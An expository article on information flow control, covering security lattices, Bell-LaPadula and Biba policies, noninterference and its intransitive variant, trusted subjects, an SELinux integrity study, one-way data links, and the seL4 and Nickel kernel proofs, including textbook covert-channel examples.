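# Endorsement and Declassification: Controlled Exceptions to Noninterference in Computing Systems and AI Assistants

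## Labels, permitted flows and the definition of noninterference

Information flow control is the part of computer security that governs where data may travel, and which results it may influence, after a program has obtained it. Access control, such as passwords and file permissions, decides only whether a program may open a file. As Sabelfeld and Myers explain in *Language-Based Information-Flow Security* (2003), an access check does nothing to stop a program that already holds the contents from passing them on through error or malice.

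Noninterference, the strictest rule in the field, requires that secret inputs never affect public outputs and that untrusted inputs never affect trusted ones. Useful systems break this rule on purpose. Declassification releases a selected secret, as when a company publishes its average salary. Endorsement accepts selected untrusted data as trusted, as when the company pays wages into a bank account entered through a web form. It is hard to make such exceptions without letting an attacker exploit them. Engineers who built shared military computers faced this problem in the 1970s, and people who build AI assistants that read e-mail from strangers face it again now.

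A small payroll program illustrates the rule. It reads a salary file, which the personnel department maintains and outsiders may not see. It also reads a calendar of pay days, which comes from personnel too but which anyone may see. Its third input is requests from a web form where anyone can type anything, which the company treats as public. The program uses these inputs to write payment orders for the bank and a notice for the company's website.

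A salary might end up on the website, which would be a failure of confidentiality, the protection of information from those who may not learn it. Or a stranger's text in the web form might change a payment order, which would be a failure of integrity. Integrity here means the protection of trusted data and decisions from the influence of untrusted sources. To guard against both failures, the system gives every piece of data and every process a label that states who may learn it and who may have influenced it. The salary file is secret and trusted, the calendar is public and trusted, and the web form is public and untrusted.

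### The lattice of labels

*A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (Denning, 1976) describes the structure a set of labels needs. The model starts from security classes, which are in effect labels, and a relation between them, written A → B, which means that information in class A may flow into class B. In this model, information flows from one place to another whenever it affects the value there, and copying is the most obvious way this happens.

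Most of the structure follows from consistency. The relation should directly permit any flow that a series of permitted steps can produce. If a program may run `b := a` and then `c := b`, it has moved a into c, so the relation must also allow `c := a`, which makes it transitive. The statement `a := a` changes nothing, so every class may flow into itself. If two classes may each flow into the other, one is redundant and the two can be merged. The result is a partial order, "partial" because some pairs of classes may permit no flow in either direction.

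The next matter is the label of a result that a program computes from several inputs. Suppose it adds a, in class A, to b, in class B. The label of the sum must be restrictive enough that both A and B may flow into it. Otherwise the system would allow `c := a + b` while forbidding `c := a`, although the two do the same thing when b is zero. It should also be no more restrictive than it has to be. If A and B may each flow into some class C, a program could copy a and b into C separately and combine them there, so the label of the combination must be able to flow into C too. The only label that meets both demands is the least upper bound of A and B, which mathematicians call their join and write A ⊔ B. An ordering of labels in which any two have a join is a lattice. (The full mathematical definition also requires a greatest lower bound for every pair. Denning shows that it exists whenever there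 are finitely many classes and one lowest class.)

The smallest useful lattice has two classes, public and secret. The military levels from unclassified to top secret form a lattice with four classes, each ranked above the last. In other lattices, some classes are not ranked against each other. In one of Denning's examples, a system holds medical, financial and criminal records, and a label is any subset of those three categories. Data derived from both medical and financial records may flow only to places whose label includes both categories. In another example, a list of employees' names is in one class and a list of their salaries is in another. The system can then control names, salaries and name-salary pairs separately, even though the pairs contain only what was already in the two lists.

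In the product of two lattices, a label has a component from each, and a flow is permitted only when both components permit it. Denning's example combines military classification levels with a set of project compartments. The same construction puts confidentiality and integrity into a single lattice. For integrity, data may flow from trusted places to untrusted ones but not the reverse, though newcomers often expect the opposite. Copying the pay-day calendar into a scratch file that anybody can edit doesn't affect the calendar, but copying from the scratch file into the payment orders lets whoever last edited the file control what the bank does.

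The product of public/secret and trusted/untrusted has four points, which form a diamond. The bottom point is public and trusted, the label of the calendar, which may flow anywhere. The left corner is secret and trusted (the salary file), the right corner is public and untrusted (the web form), and the top is secret and untrusted. Arrows run upward along the four sides, and no arrow connects the left and right corners. The join of the salary file and the web form is therefore the top. A report that lists each web request beside the sender's salary carries that label, so it may not flow to the website, which is public, or to the payment orders, which require trusted data.

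### Bell-LaPadula and its mirror image

In the 1970s, MITRE, a research contractor to the US Air Force, produced two sets of rules that let an operating system enforce such orderings. Both sets control how subjects, which are running processes, can access objects, which are files and other stores of data. David Bell and Leonard LaPadula wrote the rules for confidentiality in 1973, and MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977) restates them. A subject may observe an object only if the object's security level is no higher than the subject's, and may modify an object only if the object's level is no lower than the subject's.

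The ban on reading upward is common sense. The ban on writing downward is less obvious, but it prevents malicious programs from leaking secrets. Suppose a payroll clerk who is cleared for secrets unknowingly runs a program that contains hidden malicious code. The program can read the salary file because the clerk can, and without the ban on writing downward it could copy the salaries to a public file. With both rules in force, information moves only upward, even if the subjects misbehave.

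Kenneth Biba's 1977 report contributed the rules for integrity. It describes a database of interstate transportation routes that a great many harmless tasks read and that military logistics depends on in a national emergency. Everybody should therefore be able to read the database, but hardly anybody should be able to change it, and no single security level achieves both. Biba added a separate integrity level, based on how much damage an unauthorized change could do. His strict policy reverses the two rules.

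| Policy | A subject may read objects | A subject may write objects | Information moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bell-LaPadula (confidentiality) | at or below its own level | at or above its own level | only up |
| Biba's strict policy (integrity) | at or above its own level | at or below its own level | only down |

A further rule lets a subject invoke another subject only if the other's integrity level is no higher than its own. Flipping the integrity scale, so that the trusted end is at the bottom as in the diamond, makes the two rows of the table the same rule.

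Biba proved that the policy does what it should. Take any chain in which one subject reads a first object and writes a second, another subject reads the second and writes a third, and so on. At each link the object written has an integrity level no higher than the subject's, and the subject's is no higher than that of the object it read. So integrity can only stay level or fall along the chain, and nothing doubtful reaches a trusted file by a roundabout route. (The report also offers a looser "low-water mark" policy, in which a subject may read anything but sinks to the level of the worst thing it has read.)

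Sabelfeld and Myers point out that the symmetry between integrity and confidentiality is imperfect, because a system can damage its own data by computing wrongly, with no outsider involved. A payroll program that applies last year's tax rate to everybody breaks none of Biba's rules. MITRE left such internal threats to program verification, and integrity flow rules are meant only to control who can influence what.

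Denning observes that rules of this kind cover every possible flow through a process, whatever its code does, because anything the process has read can reach only objects labeled at least as high. But the rules are coarse. Denning and Denning (1977) note in *Certification of Programs for Secure Information Flow* that they require every input to be allowed to flow into every output, even if some outputs depend on only a few of the inputs. A payroll program that runs as one process with access to the salary file could not post even the date of payday on the website.

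### Noninterference, defined twice

Bell-LaPadula and Biba prescribe a mechanism by specifying who may open what. In 1982, Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer of SRI International separated the mechanism from the goal in *Security Policies and Security Models*. They define a security policy as a set of statements about who must not affect whom, and leave it to the designer to show that a given system satisfies them.

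Their model of a system is a machine that is always in some state. A function do(s, u, c) gives the state that results when user u issues command c in state s, and a function out(s, u) gives what user u sees in state s. A history w is a list of pairs, each a user and a command, which starts from a fixed initial state. Write wᵤ for what u sees after the history w. Now take a group of users G, delete from w every command that a member of G issued, and call the shortened history P_G(w). The definition reads:

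G does not interfere with G′ if, for every history w and every user u in G′, wᵤ = P_G(w)ᵤ.

In one possible history of the payroll office, a personnel officer enters a salary of 4,000, the web editor posts the next pay day, the officer raises the salary to 5,000, and a visitor loads the website. To test for interference, we delete the officer's two commands and replay the rest. If the visitor sees exactly the same page, and the same holds for every other possible history, then personnel does not interfere with visitors. The military's multilevel rules become a list of such statements. For every level x above a level x′, users at x or higher do not interfere with users at x′ or lower. The relation need not be transitive, and later work on information that may pass only through a fixed intermediary relied on this.

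Deleting commands removes only the secrets that entered through commands. Purdue University's *Noninterference*, a set of lecture slides on the 1982 paper, lists the definition's assumptions: the initial state contains nothing sensitive, information enters through commands, and outputs are the only way to obtain it. A salary file already on the disk when the machine started falls outside the definition. According to the slides, the definition may therefore not fit a system full of sensitive files well.

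Research on programming languages uses a second version, which places the secret in the starting memory. An attacker, in Sabelfeld and Myers's wording of the test, must not be able to observe any difference between two executions that differ only in their confidential input. To make this exact, divide a program's variables into secret and public, and write m₁ ≈ m₂ when two memories agree on all the public variables, whatever the secret ones hold. A program satisfies noninterference if the following holds for all m₁ and m₂:

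Suppose m₁ ≈ m₂. If the program finishes in m₁′ when started in m₁, and in m₂′ when started in m₂, then m₁′ ≈ m₂′.

The 1982 version deletes the secret activity and this one varies the secret value, but both rely on the same idea. If the public result does not change with the secret, it carries no information about the secret.

Whether a program satisfies noninterference depends on what the attacker is assumed to observe. The definition just given compares only the final memories of runs that finish. Jia (2025), in *Information Flow Type Systems*, gives the example of a program that loops forever if a secret number is positive and otherwise prints 1. Every run that finishes prints the same thing, so the program meets the definition, but someone who waits long enough without seeing the 1 can guess that the number is positive. A stricter definition would count the failure to finish as an output.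 Running time and electricity consumption can also leak secrets, and a proof of noninterference covers them only if its model of the attacker includes them.

For integrity, m₁ ≈ m₂ means that two memories agree on all the trusted variables but may differ on the untrusted ones, and the trusted results must agree at the end. The attacker here supplies inputs rather than reading outputs, as in confidentiality. For example, the payment orders must be the same whatever anyone types into the web form. In both cases, changing inputs that may not flow to an observer must not change what the observer sees. Goguen and Meseguer's formula also covers integrity because it does not mention secrecy. Their first example is about integrity. If the commands that create, write, modify or delete a file do not interfere with a user, then nobody can use those commands to change what that user reads in the file.

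Noninterference is in one respect less restrictive than Biba's policy. Biba's rules prevent the payment process from reading the web form at all. Noninterference allows the process to read the form, count the requests and store them, as long as the payment orders do not depend on any of it.

### Three short programs

Let `salary` be a secret variable and `notice` a public one. The simplest leak is a direct copy:

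```
notice := salary
```

If one run starts with a salary of 4,000 and another with 5,000, the public variable ends up with different values, so the program violates noninterference. Researchers call this an explicit flow because an operation moves the secret into the public variable. The integrity version, which assigns the web form's value to a payment order, fails in the same way.

The next program copies nothing:

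```
notice := 0;
if salary > 4500 then notice := 1
```

The two runs nevertheless end with 0 and 1. This is an implicit flow, in which information travels through the branch the program takes. It reveals less than the copy does, but noninterference forbids both. Jia compares the two kinds of leak by which values of the secret the attacker still considers possible. After a copy, only one value remains, while after a test like this one, the attacker knows only which side of a threshold the secret is on.

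Implicit flows are awkward to catch while a program runs. With a salary of 4,000 the program never executes the assignment inside the `if`, and someone who sees the 0 still learns something. A monitor might try to cope by raising a variable's label whenever the program assigns to it inside a branch that depends on a secret. Denning reproduces a program by J. S. Fenton that defeats this idea. Here `a` is secret, and `b` and `c` start out public:

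```
b := false; c := false;
if not a then c := true;
if not c then b := true
```

Suppose a is true. The first test fails, so c stays false and keeps its public label. The second test then succeeds and sets b to true, and b stays public because the test depends only on c, whose label is public. Suppose instead that a is false. The first test succeeds, so c becomes true and the monitor marks it secret. The second test fails, and b stays false and public. In both cases, b ends up equal to a and has a public label. The monitor fails because it tracks one run at a time and misses the assignments that the run skips. Noninterference compares runs, so monitoring a single run is not enough to establish it. A tool that inspects the program text before execution can examine both branches.

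Such a tool has a weakness of its own, which the third program brings out:

```
notice := salary;
notice := 0
```

Every run ends with `notice` at 0, so the program satisfies the definition, at least if nobody can read the variable between the two lines. A typical checker still rejects it, because it examines each assignment separately and the first one puts a secret into a public variable. Denning and Denning give another case, in which a forbidden assignment is guarded by a test for x = 0 followed immediately by a test for x ≠ 0. No run can reach the assignment, but their procedure still rejects the program.

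A more precise checker would accept more of these programs, but no checker can accept exactly the secure ones. Denning and Denning show why with a statement of the form "if f(x) halts then y := 0". To determine whether information can flow from x to y, a checker would have to decide whether an arbitrary computation ever stops. This is the halting problem, which no algorithm can solve. Their checker therefore rejects some secure programs so that it never accepts an insecure one.

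### Checking a program before it runs

Denning and Denning proposed a procedure light enough to include in an ordinary compiler. The programmer declares a label for each variable. For an assignment, the compiler takes the join of the labels on the right-hand side and verifies that it may flow into the label on the left. For an `if` or a loop, it also verifies that the label of the condition may flow into the label of every variable the body assigns. Later systems express the check on conditions using a program-counter label, which tracks how secret it is that execution has reached the current line. Inside `if salary > 4500` that label is secret, so an assignment to `notice` fails the check. After the `if`, the label returns to public because the program reaches the next line whatever the salary was.

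They proved the procedure correct relative to their own account of which statements cause which flows. Volpano, Smith and Irvine (1996) later linked the analysis to observable behaviour in *A Sound Type System for Secure Flow Analysis*. They recast it as a type system, the kind of system a compiler uses to stop a programmer from adding a number to a word, and proved that every program the type system accepts satisfies a form of noninterference.

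That theorem explains much of the property's appeal to researchers. Noninterference concerns only what an observer sees, so researchers can define it without naming a mechanism and apply it to very different ones. The Purdue slides call the definition elegant for this reason. A program can also be checked in parts. If two statements each pass, running one after the other also passes, because permitted flows are transitive. Sabelfeld and Myers likewise note that secure subsystems combine into a larger secure system as long as the types on their interfaces agree. Because the compiler does nearly all the checking in advance, the program runs at close to full speed.

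Denning and Denning describe a program that loops a hundred times. On each pass, it reads a yes-or-no flag from a public file and a number from a secret one, and adds the number to a running total if the flag is yes. After the loop, it writes the count, the total and the average to another secret file. The compiler certifies the program because every flow goes from public to secret or stays at the same level. If the program wrote the average to a public file instead, the compiler would reject it.

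## Ordinary tasks that strict rules forbid

A compiler that enforces noninterference is correct to reject a program that writes an average salary to a public file, because the average depends on secret salaries and so leaks information about them. Denning and Denning's checker also rejects some programs that leak nothing, but even a perfect checker would have to reject this one, because the task itself requires a flow that noninterference forbids. Many everyday computing tasks require such flows.

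### Six forbidden flows

Suppose a company of ten people posts its average salary on its website. If one salary is 5,000 instead of 4,000, the posted average is 100 higher. Two runs that start with the same public data then end with different public data, which noninterference forbids. The flow is explicit and runs from the secret salary file to the public website. Averaging doesn't lower the label, because the join of ten secret labels is secret.

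A login prompt breaks the rule through an implicit flow. The program compares what a person types with a stored password and branches on the result, so the secret password affects a message on a public screen. If the guess stays the same and the stored password changes, the reply can change from "refused" to "accepted". One refusal reveals very little because it eliminates only one guess, but noninterference forbids even small leaks. A login prompt satisfies it only if the reply does not depend on the stored password.

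Taken literally, noninterference also forbids private communication over any network that strangers can tap. Suppose the payroll program encrypts the salary file and sends it to the bank over the internet. The program computes the ciphertext from the salaries and a key, which are both secret, so the ciphertext counts as secret too, and the network is public. If one salary changes, different bits cross the network. An eavesdropper without the key can do nothing useful with those bits, but noninterference requires the public output to stay the same when secrets change, no matter how hard it would be to work back from the output to the secrets.

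Strict integrity rules also forbid ordinary tasks. An employee who changes banks enters the new account number in a web form, and a server reads the request and updates the payment orders. This is an explicit flow from an untrusted source to trusted data. Biba's strict policy forbids the server even to read the request. Noninterference would let the server read it but not make the change the employee wants. Karger, Austel and Toll (2000), in *A New Mandatory Security Policy Combining Secrecy and Integrity*, also criticize Biba's model for having no good way to describe programs whose purpose is to take in doubtful data and judge whether it is acceptable.

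A software update overwrites a trusted program with untrusted data from the network, which is an explicit flow. Normally the updater first checks the publisher's digital signature, which stops an attacker from installing their own code. The check doesn't restore noninterference, because whether the program file changes still depends on the downloaded data. An attacker who corrupts the download in transit makes the check fail, which leaves the old version and its known faults in place.

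Biba's rules prevent a compiler from turning downloaded source code into a program that trusted processes may run. A trusted compiler may not read the source. If the compiler is untrusted, it may read the source but can write only an untrusted program, which no trusted process may run. The forbidden flow goes from the source to the compiled program, and from there to everything the program writes.

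### Labels that float

The earliest way around such rules was to let labels change as people worked. ADEPT-50, a late-1960s time-sharing system for IBM computers, let users open any file below their own level and then relabeled the file to the highest level open at the time, a scheme called the high-water mark. The relabeling was a sensible precaution because a program working on secret material might have written some of it into any file it had open. *A Guide to Understanding Security Modeling in Trusted Systems* (Williams, 1992), a handbook from the US National Computer Security Center, describes ADEPT-50 as the first design to reflect the partial ordering of security levels.

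The standard illustration is a shared dictionary that starts out unclassified. Someone writing a confidential document looks up a word, and the dictionary becomes confidential. A colleague checks a spelling for a secret report, and it becomes secret. Then someone assembling the daily intelligence briefing consults it, and it becomes top secret. The dictionary still contains the same words, but anyone without a top-secret clearance can no longer use it.

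A system that distinguishes reading from writing can leave the dictionary's label unchanged and raise the process's label instead. But once a clerk's word processor has opened one secret memo, it can't save the canteen menu as a public file. These floating labels can also leak information, since Williams notes that Denning found implicit flows in ADEPT-50's controls.

The equivalent for integrity is Biba's low-water-mark policy, which lowers a process to the level of the least trusted data it has read. For example, a web server starts at the trusted level. Its log is also trusted, because investigators will rely on it after a break-in. The server can write to the log until it reads a packet from the internet. The policy allows this but lowers the server to the untrusted level. The system then refuses to let the server record the visit, because an untrusted process may not write to a trusted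 file. Even if the packet was harmless, the server cannot write to its log again for as long as it runs. Researchers call this self-revocation, because the process has lost a permission through its own action.

If the administrator made the log untrusted, the server could write to it, but so could any other untrusted program, including one that an intruder wants to hide. The monitoring program that reads the log for signs of attack would also drop to the untrusted level and could no longer write to its own trusted files. Starting a new server process for each packet doesn't help either, since each process loses write access to the log as soon as it has something to record. LOMAC, which later applied the low-water mark to Linux, had to find ways to cope with this problem.

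The dictionary, the word processor and the server all show label creep, the drift of data and processes towards the most restrictive label as joins accumulate. If a process starts with label ℓ₀ and reads objects labeled ℓ₁ to ℓₙ, its label becomes

ℓ₀ ⊔ ℓ₁ ⊔ … ⊔ ℓₙ.

Each read either leaves a process's label unchanged or raises it (towards secret and untrusted, on the diamond from the previous section). In a finite lattice, a process that runs long enough and reads widely enough tends to end up with the top label.

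Creep also happens in lattices without ranked levels. Karger and colleagues describe a smart card for an airline's loyalty scheme, in which the airline and each partner company has its own category. They expect a typical scheme to include 6 to 8 partner airlines, 3 or 4 car-rental companies and 10 to 15 hotel chains. A customer's account combining data from all of them would carry about 20 to 30 categories, and neither the airline nor any single partner could read it.

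A blunter remedy is to drop the restriction on reading. Irvine and Levin, in *A Cautionary Note Regarding the Data Integrity Capacity of Certain Secure Systems*, compare Biba's strict policy with a looser one called program integrity. The strict policy treats running a program as a way of reading it, while program integrity separates the two, so a trusted process may read any file but run only trusted programs. The web server could then read its packets and keep its log. But nothing would limit what a packet can make the server write, and the rule was meant to set that limit. The restriction on running programs is also easy to get around if a trusted compiler may read malicious source code and output a program labeled trusted.

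### Exempting the processes that need it

The other solution was to keep the rules strict but exempt some processes from them. A trusted subject is a process that may break the flow rules because the people responsible for the system believe it will use the exemption properly. A login server is a natural candidate, and Williams describes one with two exemptions, one to change the user identity it runs under and another to raise its own security level.

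Designers tried to keep the exemptions narrow. In the Army Secure Operating System, a process could write to a lower level only if it held a specific named exemption. It had to receive that exemption twice, once when the builders generated the system and again from the process that started it. Most processes could never hold an exemption, and the rest ran with one only when they needed it. GEMSOS, another secure operating system, gave each process two labels, the highest level it could read from and the lowest level it could write to. If the two were the same, the process was ordinary. A process that publishes the average salary would have a reading limit of secret and a writing limit of public.

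These two labels permit the program to publish the average, but they also permit it to publish a copy of the whole salary file. Only the program's code keeps the individual salaries off the website, and the flow rules don't cover what that code does. Karger and colleagues' smart card has a narrower exemption. When a customer earns miles by renting a car, the record carries both the airline's category and the rental company's. A special process removes the rental company's category so that the miles can go into the airline's account, and it may not replace that category with another partner's. That process's code still determines which records it relabels.

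Critics object that using trusted subjects exempts the most important processes from the formal model. A proof that no ordinary process can write secrets to a public file is useful, but it doesn't cover the process that is allowed to publish figures based on the salaries, which is the one an attacker who wants the salaries will target. According to Karger and colleagues, systems built on Bell-LaPadula and on Biba both needed trusted processes for administration and downgrading, and those processes typically violated the models they were part of. They call this "not an appealing procedure mathematically".

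The problem was obvious in military message systems, because people who handle classified messages have to reclassify and release them as part of the job. One design for a secure message system let its trusted processes change a message's classification. An operating-system model could constrain the text editor, but it could only exempt the operations that officers cared about most. The US military tried a system based on e-mail in the late 1970s and early 1980s, while other projects built prototypes of multilevel operating systems. After experience with both, Landwehr, Heitmeyer and McLean of the Naval Research Laboratory moved the definition of security from the operating system to the application. Their 1984 model specifies how a message system should behave, in an informal version that users can follow and a formal one for designers.

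Defenders of trusted subjects can answer that an exempt process can still be examined. Williams recommends writing explicit constraints for each exempt process, and says these can usually be much weaker than a full specification of the program. For an administrator's tool, one constraint might be that nobody can use it to edit the record of other users' actions. But Williams reports that developers often skipped this work for programs that only privileged staff run, because few people use them and there were no accepted examples to follow. The guide calls that argument weak, since people with more trust can do more damage. So the objection applies to many of the systems people built, but it doesn't show that exemptions must always go unchecked.

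### How far ordinary Linux is from Biba

If only a handful of processes needed exemptions, designers could examine each one closely. Jaeger, Sailer and Zhang (2003), in *Analyzing Integrity Protection in the SELinux Example Policy*, investigated how many processes need them in an ordinary operating system. SELinux is a module that adds centrally set access rules to Linux. A policy gives every process and file a type, and lists what each type of process may do to each type of file. The types aren't ranked, so the policy doesn't state which processes are meant to be trusted. The study used the example policy, which was intended for administrators to adapt to their own sites.

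Jaeger and colleagues first chose a trusted core, the set of processes on which the security of everything else depends. They looked at the order in which processes start one another when the machine boots, and picked process types that appear early and can start many others, since a flaw in one would be hard to contain. The draft *Integrity Verification of a Trusted Computing Base for the SELinux Example Policy* names the 12 they chose, which included the kernel, the start-up scripts, the remote-login service and the program that loads the policy.

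Jaeger and colleagues then tested this core against Biba's reading rule. A conflict exists wherever a process outside the core may write something that a process inside it may read. The policy had more than 50,000 statements, too many to compare by hand, so they used their own analysis program, Gokyo. Their published table of conflicts has 26 entries, but the true number of conflicts is much higher because Gokyo reported only one for each permission, and some entries list the untrusted writer only as "many". For the policy as a whole, they found too many conflicts to consider together.

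They resolved the 26 entries as follows:

| Resolution | Entries | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Add the writer to the trusted core | 7 | The program that sets the hardware clock |
| Remove the writer, or the object it writes, from the system | 10 | The mouse service |
| Keep the flow and sanitize the input | 4 | Network data that reaches the kernel |
| Change the policy, in two cases with some sanitizing as well | 5 | Terminals that the remote-login service shares with users |

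Sanitizing an input here means making sure the trusted program works correctly whatever the input contains. Jaeger and colleagues took the idea from Clark and Wilson's integrity model for businesses, which lets certified procedures accept untrusted data. They generally allowed sanitizing only where the trusted process reads the data but doesn't write it. If both sides can write, an untrusted process might alter the data while the trusted one is still working on it. They made an exception for a channel that the start-up scripts share with many other processes, because it should carry only simple messages. For two kinds of administrators' files that both sides can write, they proposed a mixture of policy changes and sanitizing.

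Adding a writer to the core creates work, because everything that writer reads must then be trustworthy too. Jaeger and colleagues needed five rounds to resolve every conflict, by which time the core had grown from 12 types to 30 and they had excluded 25 others from the system. The excluded types included the mail server, the printing service, the graphical display and the client that automatically obtains a network address. Few desktop users would accept losing these. The researchers had a web server in mind, which may well manage without them, but they had yet to confirm that by experiment.

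Deciding which types to trust was also partly a matter of judgment. The February 2003 draft listed 35 types as trusted, and the version published that August moved five of them, including the network-address client, to the excluded list. Another developer, Wayne Salamon, independently proposed a core of about 40 types, chosen more for basic function than for security, and only 17 of them matched the researchers' choices. For 12 of the table's 26 entries, the researchers chose a different resolution from the one Gokyo suggested.

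The analysis covers everything the policy permits, which is more than the programs do, so in this respect its count of conflicts exaggerates the danger. In one conflict, for example, the start-up scripts may read every file on the machine, although the researchers concluded that they need only details such as a file's size and date. On the other hand, the researchers had only proposed the sanitizing, and they called the proposal "quite preliminary". Network input was the hardest part because most services in the core need it, it comes in many forms, and the alternative to handling it safely was a major rewrite of the policy. The shared terminals and the trusted processes' permission to read files of every kind also remained open problems. The results support Jaeger's conclusion that "UNIX systems are not designed to meet Biba integrity".

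### Devices that can keep the rules

Some equipment does follow strict rules, and organizations with much to protect rely on it. The clearest example is the one-way data link, or data diode. In its simplest form, it is an optical cable with only a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other. A secret network can use one to import weather reports from the internet. Whatever software runs on the secret side, it can't affect the public side through the link, because no hardware can carry a signal back. An organization can even build much of a multilevel system from ordinary untrusted computers by giving each level its own machines and connecting the levels only through such links.

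A one-way link protects only one property at a time. A link that brings in weather reports keeps secrets from leaking out, but it will also deliver a malicious file. A power station can install the link in the other direction, so that sensor readings flow out to the company's offices and no command can come in. This protects the integrity of the controls but not the secrecy of the readings.

Flow rules can guarantee confidentiality more easily than integrity. Irvine and Levin examine systems in which a carefully verified component stores the data and people work on it with ordinary commercial software. Studies had shown that these systems can enforce confidentiality correctly, because software confined to one level cannot leak data to a lower level, whatever else it does with that data. Integrity also requires the software to make the changes its user asked for, which no flow rule can ensure.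 The data is therefore never more trustworthy than the programs people use to edit it, even when a verified component stores it.

Strict rules cause problems even when a sender on the public side only needs to know whether a file has arrived on the secret side. An acknowledgment is a flow from secret to public, and malicious software on the secret side could leak information by varying its timing. A pure diode allows no acknowledgments, so the sender has to transmit extra data in case some gets lost. The Naval Research Laboratory's Pump, which the survey *Security Policies* lists as an example of a multilevel secure system, sends acknowledgments to make the transfer reliable and deliberately blurs their timing, which still leaves a small leak.

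One-way links can follow strict rules because nobody on the sending side needs an answer that depends on the receiving side. General-purpose systems exist largely to give such answers. If the company put a diode in front of its payroll server, employees could send in new bank details but would never find out whether the server had accepted them. The details would also still be untrusted when they arrived, so strict rules would forbid the server from using them to pay anyone.

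## What kernels proved to satisfy noninterference give up

Operating-system kernels are the best evidence that systems less limited than data diodes can keep strict rules. A kernel is the part of an operating system that controls memory, processor time and communication between programs. Researchers have proved that several kernels satisfy some form of noninterference, and have used computers to check every step of the proofs. *Formalization of security* (2026), a survey of machine-checked proofs, also lists a processor architecture and parts of web browsers among the systems with such proofs.

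Some of these kernels still have to let secrets out, and their proofs use a modified definition of noninterference that lets information flow along certain routes.

### Fixing the route a secret may take

Suppose the payroll company wants a release program to publish the average salary. Call the personnel department H, the release program D and the website's visitors L. Information may pass from H to D and from D to L, but never directly from H to L. Goguen and Meseguer's definition can't express this policy, because it can only forbid H from interfering with L, which would stop D from publishing the average, or allow it, which would permit any leak from H to L.

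*Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies* (Rushby, 1992) describes the same problem in an encryption device. The body of each message must pass through the cipher, but the header bypasses it because the network needs to read the address. Nothing else may pass from the secret side to the network. Policies like these are intransitive, meaning that information may flow from one component to a second and from the second to a third, but not directly from the first to the third. Rushby proved that the transitive policies are exactly the multilevel ones, so assigning ranked labels to H, D and L can't describe what the company wants.

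Haigh and Young found a workable definition in the 1980s, and Rushby later formalized it and replaced one of their proof methods, which he considered wrong. They deleted a secret command only if no command from the downgrader came after it. The procedure goes backwards through the history and keeps a set S of everyone whose commands could still affect L. At first S contains only L. If the person or program that issued a command may send information directly to a member of S, the command stays and its issuer is added to S. Otherwise, the command is deleted.

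Suppose H enters a salary of 4,000, D publishes the average, H raises the salary to 5,000, and a visitor then loads the page.

| Command, latest first | S so far | May the issuer send to a member of S? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| H raises the salary | L | No | Delete |
| D publishes the average | L | Yes, to L | Keep, and add D to S |
| H enters the first salary | L, D | Yes, to D | Keep, and add H to S |

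The test compares the page after all three commands with the page after only the first two. The system passes if the raise doesn't affect the page until D publishes again. The original definition would have deleted both of H's commands, and the system would have failed because the published average depends on the first one.

Suppose D publishes the whole salary file instead of the average. The rule keeps the same two commands, the later raise still has no effect on the page, and the system still passes. Intransitive noninterference restricts which route a secret takes, but not what the downgrader releases. In a footnote about the encryption device, Rushby calls specifying what the cipher and the bypass must do "a separate problem". The definition still improves on the trusted subjects of earlier systems, because the exception is now part of the policy and a proof can show that no other program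 provides a way around it.

### The seL4 proof and its conditions

seL4 is a microkernel, a kernel reduced to a few basic services such as running threads, managing memory and passing messages. Everything else, including device drivers, runs as ordinary programs. In 2013, Murray, Matichuk and colleagues, in *seL4*, presented a proof of information-flow security that applies to the 8,830 lines of C code in the kernel. Earlier proofs for operating-system kernels had covered hand-made models of the code. The team proved the property for a shorter abstract specification, and an existing proof that the code follows the specification carried the result over to the code. The project took about 51 person-months, compared with 25 person-years for the earlier proof.

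The system's configuration divides programs and their data into partitions and sets a policy, which may be intransitive, for which partitions may send information to which. The theorem proves nonleakage, a property that compares two starting states, much like the programming-language version of noninterference. Suppose two states agree on the scheduler's data, on a partition p, and on every partition that the policy allows to influence p during the next n steps. After those n steps, the two runs must still agree on the contents of p. A partition may be able to detect that another one ran, but not what it contains. The proof assumes that all the programs are malicious and collude once the system has been set up.

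The guarantee holds only under certain conditions:

| Condition | Why the proof needs it | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Partitions and the channels between them stay as they were at the start | Handing over an access right could open a new channel, and removing a channel sends a signal to both ends | Programs can't set up new connections between partitions |
| Partitions take turns in a fixed order, for fixed times | A schedule that responded to demand would reveal how busy other partitions are | A busy partition can't use an idle one's time |
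| Only the timer may interrupt the processor | seL4 doesn't isolate one partition's device interrupts from another's | Drivers have to keep checking their devices |
| Devices don't write directly to memory | The proof's model of the hardware leaves out such writes | Programs have to move the data themselves |
| The system uses one processor | The proof doesn't cover kernels running in parallel | Additional processors stay idle |

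The ban on removing channels came from a problem the team discovered early in the proof. seL4 deletes an object when the last access right to it disappears. So when a partition gives up its right, whether seL4 deletes the object depends on whether another partition still holds one, and that can reveal information. The remedy is to keep a spare copy of every right that crosses a partition boundary and store it where no partition can reach it.

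Murray and colleagues also assume that the compiler, the hardware, the start-up code and 450 lines of assembly code are correct. They exclude timing from the theorem and name two timing leaks that existed in seL4. One involves shared caches, and the other comes from kernel calls made just before a partition's turn ends. The kernel can't switch partitions until it finishes the call or reaches a point where it can pause, so the next partition may start late.

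Murray and colleagues argue that the restrictions on interrupts, channels and direct memory access are common in existing kernels that keep programs apart. A program can still allocate memory, create threads and send messages inside its partition, and a modified version of Linux can run there with all its applications. Fixed partitions are probably acceptable for equipment that does the same job for years. The restrictions are much harder to satisfy on an office computer, where people install new programs and expect them to exchange files.

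The company could put its payroll program, its release program and its web server in three partitions. The theorem would then ensure that, timing aside, salaries can reach the web server only through the release program. But the theorem doesn't limit what the release program sends, and it assumes that everything outside the kernel, including that program, could be malicious.

### Leaks through ordinary system calls

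Even if two programs share no memory, one may be able to signal to the other through the kernel's services. A path that carries information but was not designed for communication is called a covert channel. *Nickel*, by Sigurbjarnarson, Nelson and colleagues, presents a tool that searches for such channels automatically. A developer specifies the permitted flows and what each kernel operation does, and the tool either proves noninterference or produces a counterexample.

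A kernel that numbers new threads in sequence violates noninterference. Suppose a public program starts a thread and gets number 3, a secret program starts one and gets 4, and the public program starts another and gets 5. Without the secret program's call, the public program would have gotten 3 and 4, so its second number depends on what the secret program did. The secret program could transmit the number x by starting x threads. Memory limits and error messages can leak information in similar ways. For example, a program can send one bit by taking or leaving the last free page of memory.

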